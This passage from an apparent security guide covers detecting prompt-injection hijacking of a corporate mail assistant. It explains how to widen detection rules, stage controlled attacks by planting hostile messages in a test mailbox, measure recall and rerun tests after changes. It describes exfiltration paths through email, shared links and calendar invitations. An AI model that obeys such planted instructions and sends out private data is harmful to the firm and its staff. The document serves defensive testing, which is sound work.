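Based on the scorecard, the firm could widen the sequence rule beyond email, so that its first step matches any outside content and its last step matches any new outside destination. That rule alone would then detect all 18 paths.

This resembles a method in *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which recommends first looking for a "spanning set", a group of signals that appears however an attacker carries out the technique. If there are several such sets, the engineer should prefer those specific to malicious behaviour, prioritising resistance to evasion over accuracy, and add exclusions last.

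For the assistant, this would cause more false alerts, since employees often send calendar invitations to people outside the firm. Adams and colleagues advise basing exclusions on fields that are hard for an attacker to modify. The firm could safely exclude calls that the employee approved after seeing the recipient, provided the approval record comes from a system the agent can't alter. It shouldn't exclude messages with "Invoice" in the subject line, because a hijacker can tell the agent what subject to use.

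Widening the rule also requires new log fields. The calendar tool would have to record whether an invitation came from an outsider, and the file tool who can open a shared link. If developers add the tools without these fields, the wider rule will miss most of the new paths even though it appears to cover them.

### Staging the attacks

The firm can fill in the first two rows of the scorecard by comparing records. For the inventory, it compares its list of agents with permission records and scan results, though an agent missing from all three would go unnoticed. To find incomplete traces, it can check each session for the required fields and look for emails in the mail server's log that have no matching tool call.

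Measuring recall requires attack emulation, which means carrying out realistic attacks under controlled conditions. The firm sets up a copy of the assistant with the same model, prompt and tools, and connects it to a test mailbox of invented data and a mail server that keeps all outgoing messages inside the test. The logs should go through a SIEM with the same configuration as the production one, because a rule that works in a simple test program may fail under that configuration.

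1. The team plants a test message along one path and gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising the mail.
2. It checks the test mail server, shared files and calendar to see whether any data left.
3. If the hijacking succeeded, the team checks whether the trace was complete, whether a rule fired, and how long the alert took.
4. It repeats the run several times, because the same model may respond differently to the same message.
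5. It saves the trace with the expected result, so that it can replay the attack later.

Recall should exclude attempts that the agent resisted, because counting them as misses would make the detector look worse when the model is safer. The team can report them separately as a measure of the agent's resistance.

Collecting hijackings is slow when the model is resistant. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, the team needs about 3,000 attempts to collect 60. A faster option is to replace the model with a script that makes the same tool calls as a hijacked agent. The script is enough to test a rule based only on actions, but it can't show what a real model would do next.

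Live tests reveal faults that reading a rule doesn't. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (2026) had Claude write eight rules from an analysis of a malware file, then ran the malware on a test machine. Four of the rules didn't fire. After Claude investigated and corrected them, all eight fired on the next run. The cloud machines for the whole exercise cost about $0.36.

The second run shows that the corrections worked on that malware, but other malware might carry out the same chain of operations differently. SpecterOps calls these variations "execution modalities", and its *Part 13* (2024) argues that they make a single test case insufficient for evaluating coverage. For the mail assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to test the rule against theft by email and assume that it also detects theft through shared links.

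### Replaying attacks after a change

A firm should repeat these tests whenever something changes, which software developers call regression testing. The change determines which tests the firm has to repeat.

| Change | What could go wrong | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or exclusion | The rule no longer matches a known attack | Replay saved traces through the SIEM |
| The log format or SIEM | A field arrives under another name, or not at all | Send new test calls through the whole logging system |
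| The agent's model or prompt | The hijacked agent takes different steps | Run the attacks again on the live test agent |
| A tool | The attacker gains new paths, or a rule looks for an old tool name | Update the list of paths, then run old and new attacks |

Saved traces are convenient because they give the same input every time, but they record the behaviour of the old agent. Suppose the old model always searched for the price list, while the new one opens it through a list of recent files. If the private-data rule doesn't recognise that call, it will miss the next theft even though every saved trace still passes, and only a new run would reveal the problem.

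The team also needs some attacks that its engineers haven't used to improve the rules. A fixed set makes results comparable from month to month, but recall on that set will rise as the engineers fix each miss, even if the rules get no better at catching other attacks. Someone who hasn't seen the rules should therefore write a fresh set for each major test, and the scorecard should report results for the fixed and fresh sets separately.

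The team has to count false alerts on real work, because a test mailbox has too little variety. The team can run a changed rule in the background over a few weeks of normal sessions and have analysts review the matches.

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project has created shared guidance, best practices and a playbook structure for emulating attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Their code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically from written instructions, and lets a team choose which model to test. After a model update, the team could run the same scenario on the old and new versions.

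In May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the initial code through ATLAS's GitHub site and to add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automating attack emulation. A firm with a mail assistant would probably have to extend the chatbot scenarios with a mailbox, its own tools and a check for whether a file has been sent out. It would also have to supply the list of paths, since they depend on the tools it has connected.
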